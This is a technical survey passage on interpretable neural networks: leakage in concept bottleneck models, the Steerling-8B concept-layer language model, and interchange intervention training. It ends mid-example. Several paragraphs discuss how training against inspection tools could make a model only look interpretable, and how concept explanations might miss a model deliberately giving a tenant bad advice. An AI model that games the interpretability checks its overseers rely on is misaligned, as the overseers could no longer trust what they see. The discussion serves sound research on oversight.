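Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that these models do not have a bottleneck. The concept loss requires each activation to contain its concept, but nothing prevents the activation from containing other information too. In the worst case, one activation could encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss.

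They find a related flaw in how people make corrections. Many models convert an activation into a probability with a function that only reaches 0 or 1 at infinity, so no finite activation means "certainly black". People therefore correct a concept to "yes" by setting its activation to the 95th percentile of its usual range, and to "no" by setting it to the 5th. If high activations also indicate a particular species, a correction to "yes" adds evidence for that species.

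Their remedy is to add random noise to each activation and to add a penalty to the loss:

γ × (activation − target)²

The target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The activations for all birds with black wings are therefore pulled towards the same number, which is also the number a person sets when making a correction. On this scale, probabilities of 0.91 and 0.93 correspond to activations of about 2.3 and 2.6. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so f could hardly use the difference between them.

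This works less well if many concepts leak at once. If 112 activations each had a gap of that size between crows and blackbirds, f could combine them into a total gap nearly three times the noise. The penalty discourages such gaps, but rules them out only if its value is exactly zero.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a similar penalty and reports less leakage than other methods, even with many concepts removed. However, it relies on two older measures that Parisini and colleagues had found inadequate. Both give values well above zero for models that shouldn't leak at all.

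A blunter approach is to round every score to yes or no and train f independently on true concepts. Parisini and colleagues found CTL and ICL close to zero for such *hard* models. Mahinpei and colleagues had found some leakage even with yes-or-no concepts, according to Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*. These findings are compatible, because rounding alone doesn't stop f from learning from g's mistakes, but independent training does. If g always predicts "black wing" for crows and never for blackbirds, an f trained on g's predictions can use that error to tell the two birds apart.

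Independent training lowers accuracy. On a subset of 15 bird species, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, report 66.2% accuracy with independent training and 91.3% for a network with no bottleneck. The gap was much smaller on news articles (86.6% against 90.6%), so the loss in accuracy depends on how well the concepts cover the task.

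### Bottlenecks added after training

Labelling concepts is expensive, so some developers freeze a trained network and fit a small layer that turns its activations into concept scores. The concept labels come from another dataset or from an image-and-text model. A new classifier then learns to predict from the scores. The resulting model is called a *post-hoc* concept bottleneck.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that we can learn little about these models from their accuracy. Scores made from random combinations of activations gave about the same accuracy as an equal number of real concepts. With enough random combinations, a classifier can recover the original activations and ignore the concepts.

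Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept layer faithful if its scores match the true concepts. This is narrower than the usual meaning, since the classifier that takes these scores as input can use a correct score for something else. On pictures of coloured shapes, a layer trained on visually different images got 77% of concepts right, but the learned classifier still identified every object. When they replaced this classifier with the correct rule for identifying objects from their concepts, accuracy dropped to 21%, so the learned classifier had been compensating for wrong concepts.

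Correct concepts and low leakage turned out to be separate properties. A layer trained on the right images made no concept errors, but its classifier had a leakage score of 0.56. The layer trained on different images had a concept error of 0.49 but a lower leakage score of 0.41. If the correct rule replaces the classifier, leakage is zero by definition, however wrong the concepts are. A developer who tested only for leakage could therefore approve a model whose concepts mean something other than intended.

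### The defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that researchers are wrong to treat leakage as a fault to eliminate, because concept lists are nearly always incomplete. Nobody can list every feature that distinguishes 200 bird species, and a model restricted to an incomplete list cannot predict well. Users won't accept a large loss of accuracy in exchange for interpretability, so a practical model needs some way to use information that isn't on the list.

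The robot benchmark supports the premise. Even with every listed concept corrected, the model was right on only 77% of the robots whose foot shapes were missing from the concept list, compared with 92% of the others.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions:

- *Sufficiency*: the unnamed part of the model's representation contains everything the input reveals about the label that the named concepts do not.
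- *Localisation*: what each concept reveals about the label is in the activation that a correction changes, not scattered elsewhere.

The proposed method adds a third loss, the label loss after replacing every concept with its true value. This rewards the model for giving good answers after someone corrects its concepts, while allowing extra information to remain. Localisation is hard to train for directly, but Espinosa Zarlenga expects it to follow because using the corrected activation is simpler than storing a second copy of the concept elsewhere.

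The main experiment used the birds with only 22 concepts. A *hybrid* model had those 22 plus 500 activations with no assigned meaning, so information could easily bypass the concepts. With the new loss, it identified 73.3% of the birds, against 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck, and its concept scores were almost as good as the bottleneck's. It also benefited more from corrections. Without the new loss, large hybrids improved little when corrected.

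Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species to check whether the two models used the concepts in the same way. On average, 4.3 of the five matched. Two bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting point matched on 4.5, while a hybrid trained without the new loss matched on 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that if the non-leaky model is interpretable, the hybrid should be too. Like the hybrid, a non-leaky model with an incomplete concept list gives a partial account of the task, and it is less accurate.

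This is a good answer to the claim that leakage always ruins corrections, but it does less to show that the explanations are faithful. The hybrid's advantage of 26 percentage points must come from something other than the 22 concepts, and matching the largest weights doesn't show how much the other 500 activations contribute to a given prediction. An incomplete explanation can be faithful if its reader knows what is missing, but a list of 22 scores doesn't show when the answer came from something other than those concepts.

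Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. But the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. A leaky model might pick up signs of spread and encode them in the score for grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would unknowingly delete the information about spread. Espinosa Zarlenga's method is meant to keep that information in an activation the doctor doesn't change, which is safer, though the doctor still wouldn't see it.

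*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, October 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored, weakens the defence. It proves that correcting a concept can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly, sufficiency holds as nearly as one likes, and f is the best possible classifier for the scores it receives. This can happen because a correction changes the concept but doesn't change the unnamed activations. Suppose an unnamed activation records whether the bird is the species that the wing score suggests or the other one. If a person then corrects the wing score, that activation indicates the wrong species.

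Verghese and colleagues also found that training on full correction doesn't reliably prevent harm from *partial* correction. A busy expert will fix two or three concepts out of a hundred, and accuracy can fall after those few fixes even when correcting every concept would give a good result. They added a loss that penalises any correction that makes the prediction worse than it was after the previous corrections. Combined with the earlier loss, it substantially reduced how often partial corrections did harm and how much harm they did.

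### Training on a leakage score

To reduce leakage, Moreau and colleagues added a term based on CTL to the loss of their model, f-CBM. The term penalizes the squared difference between the information in each score and the information in the true concept. On news articles, it cut CTL by 73%, from 0.279 to 0.075, and accuracy barely changed.

Because f-CBM was trained to lower CTL, a lower CTL is only weak evidence that it leaks less. ICL also fell, although the penalty didn't include it, but this adds only modest support because the two measures already rose and fell together in the team's earlier models. Simulated corrections are a better test, and f-CBM was the only one of the four methods compared that kept improving as corrections accumulated. However, the methods differed in other ways too, and the "true" concept values were similarity scores computed by other networks, not human judgements.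 The result suggests that the training did reduce leakage, at least for this model, but it doesn't show that CTL alone is still a reliable measure of leakage once a model has been trained to lower it.

CTL could also fail without anyone training on it, because it measures only extra information in the concept scores and misses information that takes another route. Before any correction, one design in the robot benchmark, called ECBM, predicts the label from an encoding of the image, not from its concept scores. A model like this could get a CTL near zero even though its concept scores played no part in the prediction. Training a model on CTL would reward it for using any such route it had.

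The f-CBM model has no such route, but the leakage score can still miss information. CTL is an average over concepts, and f-CBM's published average of 0.005 on news articles covers 195 of them, so many small leaks could add up. Concepts can also leak in combination. Suppose that crows and blackbirds both have black wings and black beaks, and that the model gives each bird one score for its wings and one for its beak. Crows get two matching scores, either both 0.91 or both 0.93 at random, while blackbirds get one 0.91 and one 0.93, in random order. Neither score alone distinguishes the birds or predicts the other score, so CTL and ICL both miss the leak, but a classifier that checks whether the scores match will always be right. The final classifier in f-CBM couldn't make this check because it adds up a separate contribution from each concept, but a more flexible one could.

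Makonnen and colleagues propose a measure that would detect this leakage. They train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the model's scores together. Any improvement by the second classifier over the first counts as leakage, including leakage that only appears when scores are combined. To detect leakage in a model like ECBM, the second classifier would also need every other input that the label predictor receives. The measure depends on how good the two classifiers are, and in some small simulated datasets it gave negative values, even though leakage can't be negative.

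## Steerling-8B, a language model trained with a concept layer

The company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, in February 2026. In its last step, the model scores each word it might write by adding up contributions from concepts. Guide Labs named 33,732 of these concepts before training, including "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations".

Earlier concept bottlenecks for text handled narrower tasks. Text Bottleneck Models used GPT-4 to identify the concepts in each text and fitted a simple classifier to the answers. This took so many queries that its developers tested only 250 texts per dataset. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) avoided those queries, handled datasets of more than 500,000 texts, and could generate text. But its concepts came from another language model, its bottleneck was at the last layer, and each model served a single task,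 as *Concept Layers* (2025) points out. Steerling-8B also takes its concepts from another language model and has its bottleneck at the last layer, but is a general-purpose model.

### Where the names come from

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes how the company labelled its training text. Mistral Small, an open language model, tagged 44 million short passages. An algorithm clustered the 14 million distinct tags, discarded incoherent clusters and merged near-duplicates. Mistral Small named the remaining clusters, and a smaller model then labelled all 11 billion passages.

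To check the names, Guide Labs showed nine people the characteristic words of 100 concepts. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their answers and found the words incoherent in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, people also rated possible names without knowing who had written them. Mistral's names scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people. So most names seem to describe the labelled text well, but this doesn't show that the trained model's activations match them.

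### Splitting a score into contributions

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, an ordinary model computes a list of numbers, h, from the text so far. The output layer has a fixed list of the same length, W, for each token. It scores a token by multiplying each number in h by the matching number in W and adding up the results, written h · W. The higher the score, the more likely the model is to write that token.

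Steerling-8B first splits h into three lists:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

Each concept has a fixed vector and an activation between 0 and 1, which two small networks compute from h. The named part is the sum of the named concepts' vectors, each multiplied by its activation. The unnamed part is the same kind of sum over 101,196 concepts that the model learns on its own. The residual is what remains of h after subtracting both parts.

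The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the score splits in the same way. As Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, explain, a concept's contribution to a token's score is

activation × (concept's vector · W).

This invented example uses lists of two numbers instead of the real model's 4,096. The text is "My landlord won't return my", and the token is "deposit", with W = (3, 1). If h = (2.7, 2.5), the score is 3 × 2.7 + 1 × 2.5 = 10.6.

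| Part | Activation | Vector | Activation × vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenancy law (named) | 0.8 | (2, 1) | (1.6, 0.8) | 5.6 |
| Cookery (named) | 0.1 | (−1, 2) | (−0.1, 0.2) | −0.1 |
| Unnamed concept | 0.5 | (2, 2) | (1.0, 1.0) | 4.0 |
| Residual | | | (0.2, 0.5) | 1.1 |
| Total | | | (2.7, 2.5) | 10.6 |

If someone sets the activation of "tenancy law" to zero and leaves the other rows alone, the score falls by exactly 5.6.

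This exactness is easy to get, though, because the residual is defined as the remainder. The rows would add up to h even if the concept vectors were random numbers. If the software recalculated the residual after someone switched off "tenancy law", the residual would absorb the missing (1.6, 0.8) and the score would stay at 10.6. Anyone could split the scores of an ordinary language model in this way. The split is informative only if training makes the model put its information into the concepts.

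The design that Ismail and colleagues described in December 2025 had no residual, so every score had to come from concepts. But Guide Labs later tested small models and found that leaving out the residual lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, from about 0.36 to 0.31 (guessing gives 0.25). The released model therefore includes a residual.

### What training rewards

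Steerling-8B's main training used four losses:

- The *language-modelling loss* rewards the model for predicting hidden tokens.
- The *concept loss* compares the named activations with the labels. A label says only that a concept appears somewhere in a passage, so the loss uses the probability that it appears at least once. If a concept's activations on three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, that probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.
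- The *reconstruction loss* trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce whatever the named ones leave out of h, which shrinks the residual.
- The *independence loss* penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts.

Training also dropped the residual at random so that the model couldn't depend on it. To limit leakage, training often replaced the model's named activations with the true labels, similar to the independent training of a concept bottleneck. The last phase gradually ended this replacement so that the model would learn to work from its own activations. The end of training was therefore closer to joint training, which carries a risk of leakage, and Guide Labs doesn't report a leakage score.

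### Five conditions for interpretability

Guide Labs calls a model inherently interpretable if its training produces explanations that meet five conditions. Three of them make up *causal faithfulness*:

1. *Nativeness*: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. *Agreement*: the explanation predicts how much an intervention will change the score, within a stated tolerance.
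3. *Validity*: training prepared the model for that kind of intervention. For example, Steerling-8B learned from text with hidden tokens, so hiding a token is not a strange input for it.

The other two make up *semantic faithfulness*:

4. *Interpretation*: the name of each variable accurately describes what the variable encodes.
5. *Coverage*: the variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

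A concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender can pass the first three conditions. Its contribution to the score is exactly as stated, but its name describes only part of the information it carries. Leakage is therefore a semantic failure that can occur without a causal failure.

Steerling-8B's structure guarantees nativeness and agreement for changes to the concept activations, as long as the residual stays fixed. Interpretation and coverage must be measured because the structure does not guarantee them. Guide Labs says the definition covers particular kinds of explanation and does not make the whole model understandable.

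### Scaling up to 8 billion weights

All the published figures on Steerling-8B come from Guide Labs, and no one outside the company seems to have tested them yet. The company has released the model's weights, so other researchers could check the figures.

Guide Labs first trained small models with and without the concept layer. Some were ordinary language models, which write one token at a time, and others were diffusion models like Steerling-8B, which fill in hidden tokens a block at a time. In both kinds of model, the layer made predictions slightly worse, but the gap didn't grow with training compute. Based on curves fitted to the small models, the expected language-modelling loss for Steerling-8B was 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72.

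That is a good forecast, since Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest of the small models. But Guide Labs doesn't report an 8-billion-weight model trained the same way without the layer, so the penalty for adding the layer at that size is an estimate.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 across seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, had averages between 48.2 and 67.3. Guide Labs says Steerling-8B is within about 10% of them on average, which is roughly right, although the best of them, OLMo 2, scored almost 16 points higher.

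The small models also provided forecasts for four measures of interpretability:

| Measure | Forecast | Steerling-8B | Did training optimise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | Yes |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.19 | 1.55 | Yes |
| Concept contribution (0 to 1) | 0.919 | 0.876 | Nearly |
| Concept alignment (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.77 | Not until the last phase |

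Guide Labs measured concept loss and independence loss on text not used in training. Good scores therefore show that what the model learned carries over to new text. But training minimised these same two losses, so good scores are only weak evidence that the concepts match their names.

*Concept contribution* is the share of the score that comes from concepts rather than the residual, calculated using absolute values. In the example above, the named concepts contribute 5.5 and the unnamed one 4.0, so the share is (5.5 + 4.0) / (5.5 + 4.0 + 1.1), or about 0.90. No loss included this formula, but the reconstruction loss and the random dropping of the residual both increase the concept contribution.

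*Concept alignment* is closer to an independent check. For each concept in a sample, Guide Labs found the tokens whose scores the concept's vector raises most, then had a language model rate how well those tokens fit the concept's name. No loss in the main training run rewarded such a match. A loss in the last phase nearly did, but alignment was already 3.73 before that phase and rose only to 3.77.

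Even so, this measure is not fully independent, because the judge, Mistral Small, had also written the names. Guide Labs also used alignment scores from small models, about 3.7 with one setting and 2.6 with another, to choose how often to substitute true labels in the main run. Choosing between two settings optimizes for a measure far less than training on it does, so the score is probably still informative. However, it covers only a concept's effect on the output. A concept could make the right words more likely and still become active for the wrong reasons.

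### How much of the score has a name

The 0.876 figure includes the unnamed concepts, and the technical report doesn't give a separate figure for the named ones, which could be much lower. In the example, the named concepts supply about half of the score, but concept contribution would still be 0.90 if they contributed 0.5 and the unnamed concept contributed 9.0.

The unnamed concepts seem to supply much of the information the model uses to predict the next word. When Guide Labs compressed only the unnamed vectors in a small model, concept contribution fell from about 0.90 to 0.80. Most named concepts are also topics, and their labels apply to whole passages. A passage's topic, such as tenancy law, doesn't determine whether the next word should be "the" or "a", so that information probably has to come from somewhere else.

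Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports unnamed concepts for British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. Although the model is meant to be interpretable by construction, researchers worked out what these concepts meant by inspection, looking after training at the tokens they promote. On the company's own coherence score, most unnamed concepts scored about 0.20 to 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for named ones.

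Concept contribution can also mislead because it ignores minus signs. If the named concepts added 10 to a score, the unnamed ones subtracted 10 and the residual added 2, concept contribution would be 20/22, or 0.91, even though the net score came entirely from the residual. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes a better check, which is to remove the residual from the finished model. This had only a small effect on several benchmarks, so the named and unnamed concepts together do seem to carry most of the information. Removing the unnamed concepts as well would show how much the named ones can do alone.

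### Problems in the full training run

The independence loss stayed low for the first two thirds of the main run, then rose sharply, which meant that the named and unnamed concepts increasingly carried the same information. Guide Labs attributes the rise to two planned changes in training. By then, most of the tokens in each text were hidden, and training relied more on the model's own concept activations. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but tests on small models hadn't shown the problem.

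In the last phase, Guide Labs hid fewer tokens and added a penalty for correlation between the named concepts and the residual. The independence loss fell 19%, from 1.91 to 1.55. The final value is better than the forecast of 2.19, but these changes account for part of the difference.

The other problem was steering, or pushing the model towards a concept. Researchers add the concept's vector to the activations in several of the layers below the concept layer. They then give the text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expresses the concept and one for how well it reads. The table shows averages over 72 concepts. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low.

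| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before the last phase | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the last phase | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Before the last phase, steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but it damaged the writing. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the steering. This matters for faithfulness because the exact split applies only at the concept layer. A vector that represents tenancy law there need not have any meaning in the layers below.

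Guide Labs repaired this in four short phases by adding concept vectors during training. One new loss rewarded activation of the concept, and another rewarded words typical of the concept in the output. Steering improved on both scores, and a test on a small part of the training data showed little change in the model's other abilities. Steering still only roughly matched prompting, whose scores Guide Labs had measured before the repair.

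### Whether the concepts drive the decision

A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. It calls this training an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against the tools that people use to inspect it.

The objection fails if taken literally, because each active concept adds a known amount to the score, and removing the concept changes the score by that amount. The generated text also provides evidence against it. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) steered the model towards 100 concepts, which raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 out of 2 but reduced quality by 16%.

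But the concept layer comes after 32 ordinary layers, which process the text and compute h, and nothing in the design makes those layers use named concepts. They may have determined the answer "deposit" before the concept layer extracts "tenancy law" from h, much as the selector in a rationale model can determine the answer before it selects any words. The explanation would then describe the final sum correctly but leave out how the model reached its answer. The exact split also covers only one scoring step. Once a changed token becomes part of the text, it affects later tokens in ways the formula doesn't predict.

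Steerling-8B's named concepts all label what a passage contains, which limits what an overseer can learn from them. About 33,606 describe content, 80 describe tone, 38 describe groups of people, and only 8 relate to alignment. If the model gave a tenant deliberately bad advice, the explanation might list tenancy law and a friendly tone, just as it would for good advice.

Control over the output may be more useful. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that changing concept activations cut harmful answers to a set of dangerous requests from 80% to 29%. One method suppresses the concepts that are active in a harmful answer. Another copies in the activations that go with "I cannot help with that". Copying reproduces the pattern behind a refusal, so it could work even if every concept had the wrong name. The result is better evidence that the concept layer controls the output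 than that the names are accurate. Guide Labs says it has only begun to stress-test the method.

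## Interchange intervention training

The concept layer in Steerling-8B shows how the model computes its last step, but not how the earlier layers reached their result. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced interchange intervention training (IIT), which targets those earlier steps. A researcher writes a simple procedure for a task and picks the activations that should hold each intermediate result. Training then pushes the network to use those activations the way the procedure uses the corresponding results.

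### Swapping activations between two inputs

A procedure for adding three numbers might compute S = x + y and then S + z. A procedure in this form, with variables that depend on one another, is a *causal model*. An *interchange intervention* uses two inputs, for example a *base* of 1, 2, 3 and a *source* of 4, 5, 6. It computes S on the source, which gives 9, and then runs the base with that 9 in place of its own S. The result is 9 + 3 = 12, which is not the correct sum for either input.

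We can do the same to a network. If a group of activations has the same causal role as S, then copying those activations from the source run into the base run should make the network output 12 too. If it outputs another number, those activations don't have that role, even if the network always adds correctly.

Write swap(M, b, s, V) for the output of a model M on base b when V takes the value it would have on source s. Let C be the causal model, N the network, V a variable in C, and A the activations that the researcher has matched with V. This matching is the *alignment*. The causal model is a *causal abstraction* of the network, for that variable and alignment, if

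swap(C, b, s, V) = swap(N, b, s, A) for every pair of inputs b and s.

A network outputs a score for each possible answer, so "equal" here means that its highest-scoring answer matches. Geiger and colleagues hold that a causal model which meets this condition is a faithful interpretation of the network. Few networks meet it exactly, so they also define a graded version:

interchange intervention accuracy = pairs on which the two outputs match ÷ all pairs

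The alignment specifies where the network is claimed to represent each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not establish this by itself. In the strictest definition, the alignment divides the activations into non-overlapping blocks, one for each variable and one for whatever is left over.

IIT turns the condition into a loss. One training step goes like this:

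1. Pick a base and a source.
2. Make the swap in the causal model. The output becomes the label.
3. Make the matching swap in the network.
4. Measure how far the network's output is from the label, and adjust the weights to reduce the difference.

The copied activations came from the source run, so the correction passes back through both runs, and weights below the swap get an adjustment from each. Developers usually add the interchange loss to the ordinary loss for correct answers.

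Zero loss guarantees the abstraction if each term of the loss can be zero only when the two outputs match. The total loss is a sum over pairs, and no term is negative, so a total of zero means that every term is zero. The outputs then match on every pair, which is the definition of causal abstraction.

In practice, training doesn't reach zero loss on every pair of inputs. The usual loss for choosing among answers shrinks as the network gives the right answer a higher probability, but it doesn't reach zero, and nobody can run every pair. Fortunately, the converse of the theorem is false. A network can satisfy the definition while its loss is still well above zero, because only the highest-scoring answer has to be right.

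### A network that computes AND

Geiger and colleagues illustrate all this with a network small enough to check by hand. It should answer "true" only if both its inputs are true. With true as 1 and false as 0, it computes two hidden numbers and adds them:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1

The answer is "true" if the output is above zero. All four inputs come out right:

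| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True |
| True, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | False |
| False, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | False |
| False, false | 0 | 0 | −1 | False |

The causal model has a variable V₁ that copies the first input, a variable V₂ that copies the second, and an output that is true if both are true. The alignment matches V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂.

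Suppose the base is (true, true), the source is (true, false), and we swap the first variable. V₁ is true on both inputs, so the causal model still outputs "true". But h₁ drops from 0.50 to 0.45, and the network computes 0.45 + 0.55 − 1 = 0. Because this is not above zero, the network outputs "false".

With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, there are 32 interchanges. The network fails six of them, which gives an interchange accuracy of 26/32, or 81.25%. That is only 6.25 percentage points better than a network that always answered "false", because "false" is the right answer in 24 of the 32 cases. Of the eight cases where the right answer is "true", the network gets only two right, and in both the base and the source are the same input.

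The table shows every combination of hidden numbers that should give "true". Each arises from two interchanges, one that swaps h₁ and one that swaps h₂.

| h₁ comes from | h₂ comes from | Output before training | Output after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, true | True, true | 0.50 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.05 | 0.23 |
| True, true | False, true | 0.50 + 0.50 − 1 = 0 | 0.18 |
| True, false | True, true | 0.45 + 0.55 − 1 = 0 | 0.18 |
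| True, false | False, true | 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05 | 0.13 |

The fault is in the two small weights of 0.05. The main weights add up to only 0.95, short of 1, so the network gets (true, true) right only because each hidden number also picks up 0.05 from the other input. This is leakage, as in a concept bottleneck. The hidden number h₁ is supposed to stand for the first input, but its exact value also depends on the second, and the network's answer relies on that difference.

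A single training update on one swap fixes all six failures, so all 32 interchanges now match. The published weights are consistent with an update on the last row of the table, where the output was −0.05 and the label was "true". The main weights rise from 0.45 to 0.5012 and from 0.5 to 0.5512, the bias from −1 to −0.9488, and the output weights from 1 to 1.0231 and 1.0256. The two small weights stay at 0.05 because the inputs they multiply were both 0 in that swap.

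The first hidden number still leaks information about the second input. It is 0.5512 when both inputs are true and 0.5012 when only the first is, but this difference no longer changes any answer. An interchange accuracy of 100% therefore doesn't guarantee that an activation contains only the value of its variable, which the leakage measures for concept bottlenecks would require.

The first network makes its mistakes only in states that it never reaches on its own, since no input gives h₁ = 0.45 together with h₂ = 0.50. One could object that these mistakes therefore don't matter, but a test has to go beyond ordinary inputs to tell apart procedures that give the same answers to all of them. Interchanges at least go no further than they must, because each half of a swapped state comes from some real input.

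### Experiments on digits, commands and sentences

The largest of the original results came from a puzzle with four handwritten digits in a square. The top-left digit points to the answer. Digits 0 to 3 point to the top right, 4 to 6 to the bottom left, and 7 to 9 to the bottom right. The training images never had a 1, 2 or 3 at top right, a 4, 5 or 6 at bottom left, or a 0, 7, 8 or 9 at bottom right. The test was whether a network could handle the placements missing from training.

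Geiger and colleagues aligned the causal model's variables, one for each digit, with the four quadrants of an early layer in an image network. They also allowed swaps between positions, so the activations for a 2 at bottom right could replace those for a digit at top right. Every version of the network got more than 99% of the training images right.

| Training | Test answers right | Interchange accuracy, training images | Interchange accuracy, test images |
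|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| Standard, plus probes for the four digits | 0% | 89.35% | 20.50% |
| Standard, plus images with digits swapped | 90.90% | 98.90% | 92.00% |
| IIT | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |
| IIT, plus probes for the four digits | 96.01% | 99.10% | 96.64% |
| IIT without swaps between positions | 0.09% | 99.47% | 16.88% |

The second row shows that a network can contain information without using it. In that version, training pushed each quadrant to contain its digit in a form a probe could read, but the network still failed every test image.

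The third row makes the comparison of 0% with 93.93% look less impressive. Geiger and colleagues got most of the same gain by pasting digits from one training image into another, without changing the network's internal activations. In an early layer where each quadrant sits directly above its own digit, swapping activations is much like swapping pieces of the image. Much of the benefit of IIT here probably comes from showing the network digit combinations missing from the training images. The last row supports this, since the method fails almost completely without swaps between positions.

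In their second task, ReaSCAN, the network receives a small grid world and a command such as "walk to the yellow square", and has to produce the moves. The causal model works out the target's size, colour and shape, finds the target, and computes the horizontal and vertical distance to it. Each test held out one kind of case: a combination of colour and shape, a combination of size and shape, a direction of travel, or any route of more than ten moves. The figures are the share of commands for which the network got every move right.

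| Training | New colour | New size | New direction | Longer route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.0% | 41.7% | 0% | 5.7% |
| Standard, plus probes | 76.9% | 39.5% | 0% | 9.1% |
| IIT | 74.1% | 65.7% | 0.3% | 10.2% |
| IIT, plus probes | 80.4% | 74.8% | 14.7% | 25.8% |

Interchange accuracy follows a similar pattern. For the best version, it was 70.7% and 75.3% on the tests with new colours and sizes, but only 11.8% and 8.5% on those with new directions and longer routes. So the causal model describes what the network does fairly well on the first two tests but poorly on the other two.

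The third experiment is the most informative about faithfulness. The task, called MQNLI, is to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The causal model first computes how the verb phrases are related. For example, "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eats some bread". The model then uses that relation to compare the whole sentences. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, and aligned the verb-phrase relation with activations above the verb of the first sentence.

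Ordinary training on extra sentences, made by swapping verb phrases between examples, produced a model that answered perfectly but had very low interchange accuracy. With IIT at the sixth layer or later, answer accuracy and interchange accuracy were both close to 100%. Nobody could have distinguished the two models by their answers alone.

The low score shows that the researchers' account, including its claim about where the relation was located, would have been false of a model that behaved perfectly. It doesn't prove that the model trained on extra sentences used some other procedure, because that model may have computed the same relation in other activations.

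### What a person has to supply

To use IIT, someone must already know a good procedure for the task and be able to guess where a network might carry it out. The results depend on both the procedure and the location chosen. In the digit puzzle, aligning the procedure's variables with later layers didn't work. On ReaSCAN, the choice of alignment and the way of pairing inputs both substantially changed the results.

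*Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) addresses a task with an obvious procedure. Language models process text as tokens, not letters, so they often lack information about how a token is spelled. The researchers gave each letter a slot of 16 activations and trained a model with swaps between slots. If the task is to reverse "abc", and the slot for the first letter of "def" replaces the slot for the third letter of "abc", the output should be "dba". The trained models did better than models that process text letter by letter on tasks that need both meaning and context, such as correcting a misspelling that could have come from two different words. They did worse on tasks that need only one of these or neither, such as unscrambling a word or reversing a string.

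In medicine, the right procedure for a network to follow is less obvious. Esponera and Cinà (2025), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, trained a network to predict the blood glucose of people with type 1 diabetes at four times between 30 minutes and two hours after breakfast. Their causal model was a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for preclinical trials. It has 13 variables, such as the insulin in the liver, and the network had a module for each. IIT gave a lower error than standard training at all four times. The loss can also be computed separately for each variable, which shows which parts of the physiology the network has captured.

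However, all the patients were simulated, and the researchers had to alter the simulator before the network could match it. They compressed time into a single step, which created loops between some variables, and then deleted terms from the equations to remove the loops. They warn that if the causal model is wrong, IIT will train the network to agree with the wrong model. A doctor could then take high interchange accuracy as evidence that the network follows the causal model, but not that it is right about the patient.

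The need to write a causal model in advance also limits how much interchange intervention training helps an overseer. We can write one for following a pointer or reversing a string, but nobody can write one for giving good legal advice. Overseers worry most about a capable system doing something that nobody thought to describe, which a model written in advance would leave out.

### Parts of the network that nobody aligned

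IIT never swaps activations outside the alignment, so it leaves them free to do anything that doesn't spoil the swaps. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, illustrate the problem with a network that should compute 3x + 2 and has three parts, only one of them aligned. Here is one way it can go wrong, with invented numbers. Let the parts be

A = 3x, B = 3x and C = −3x,

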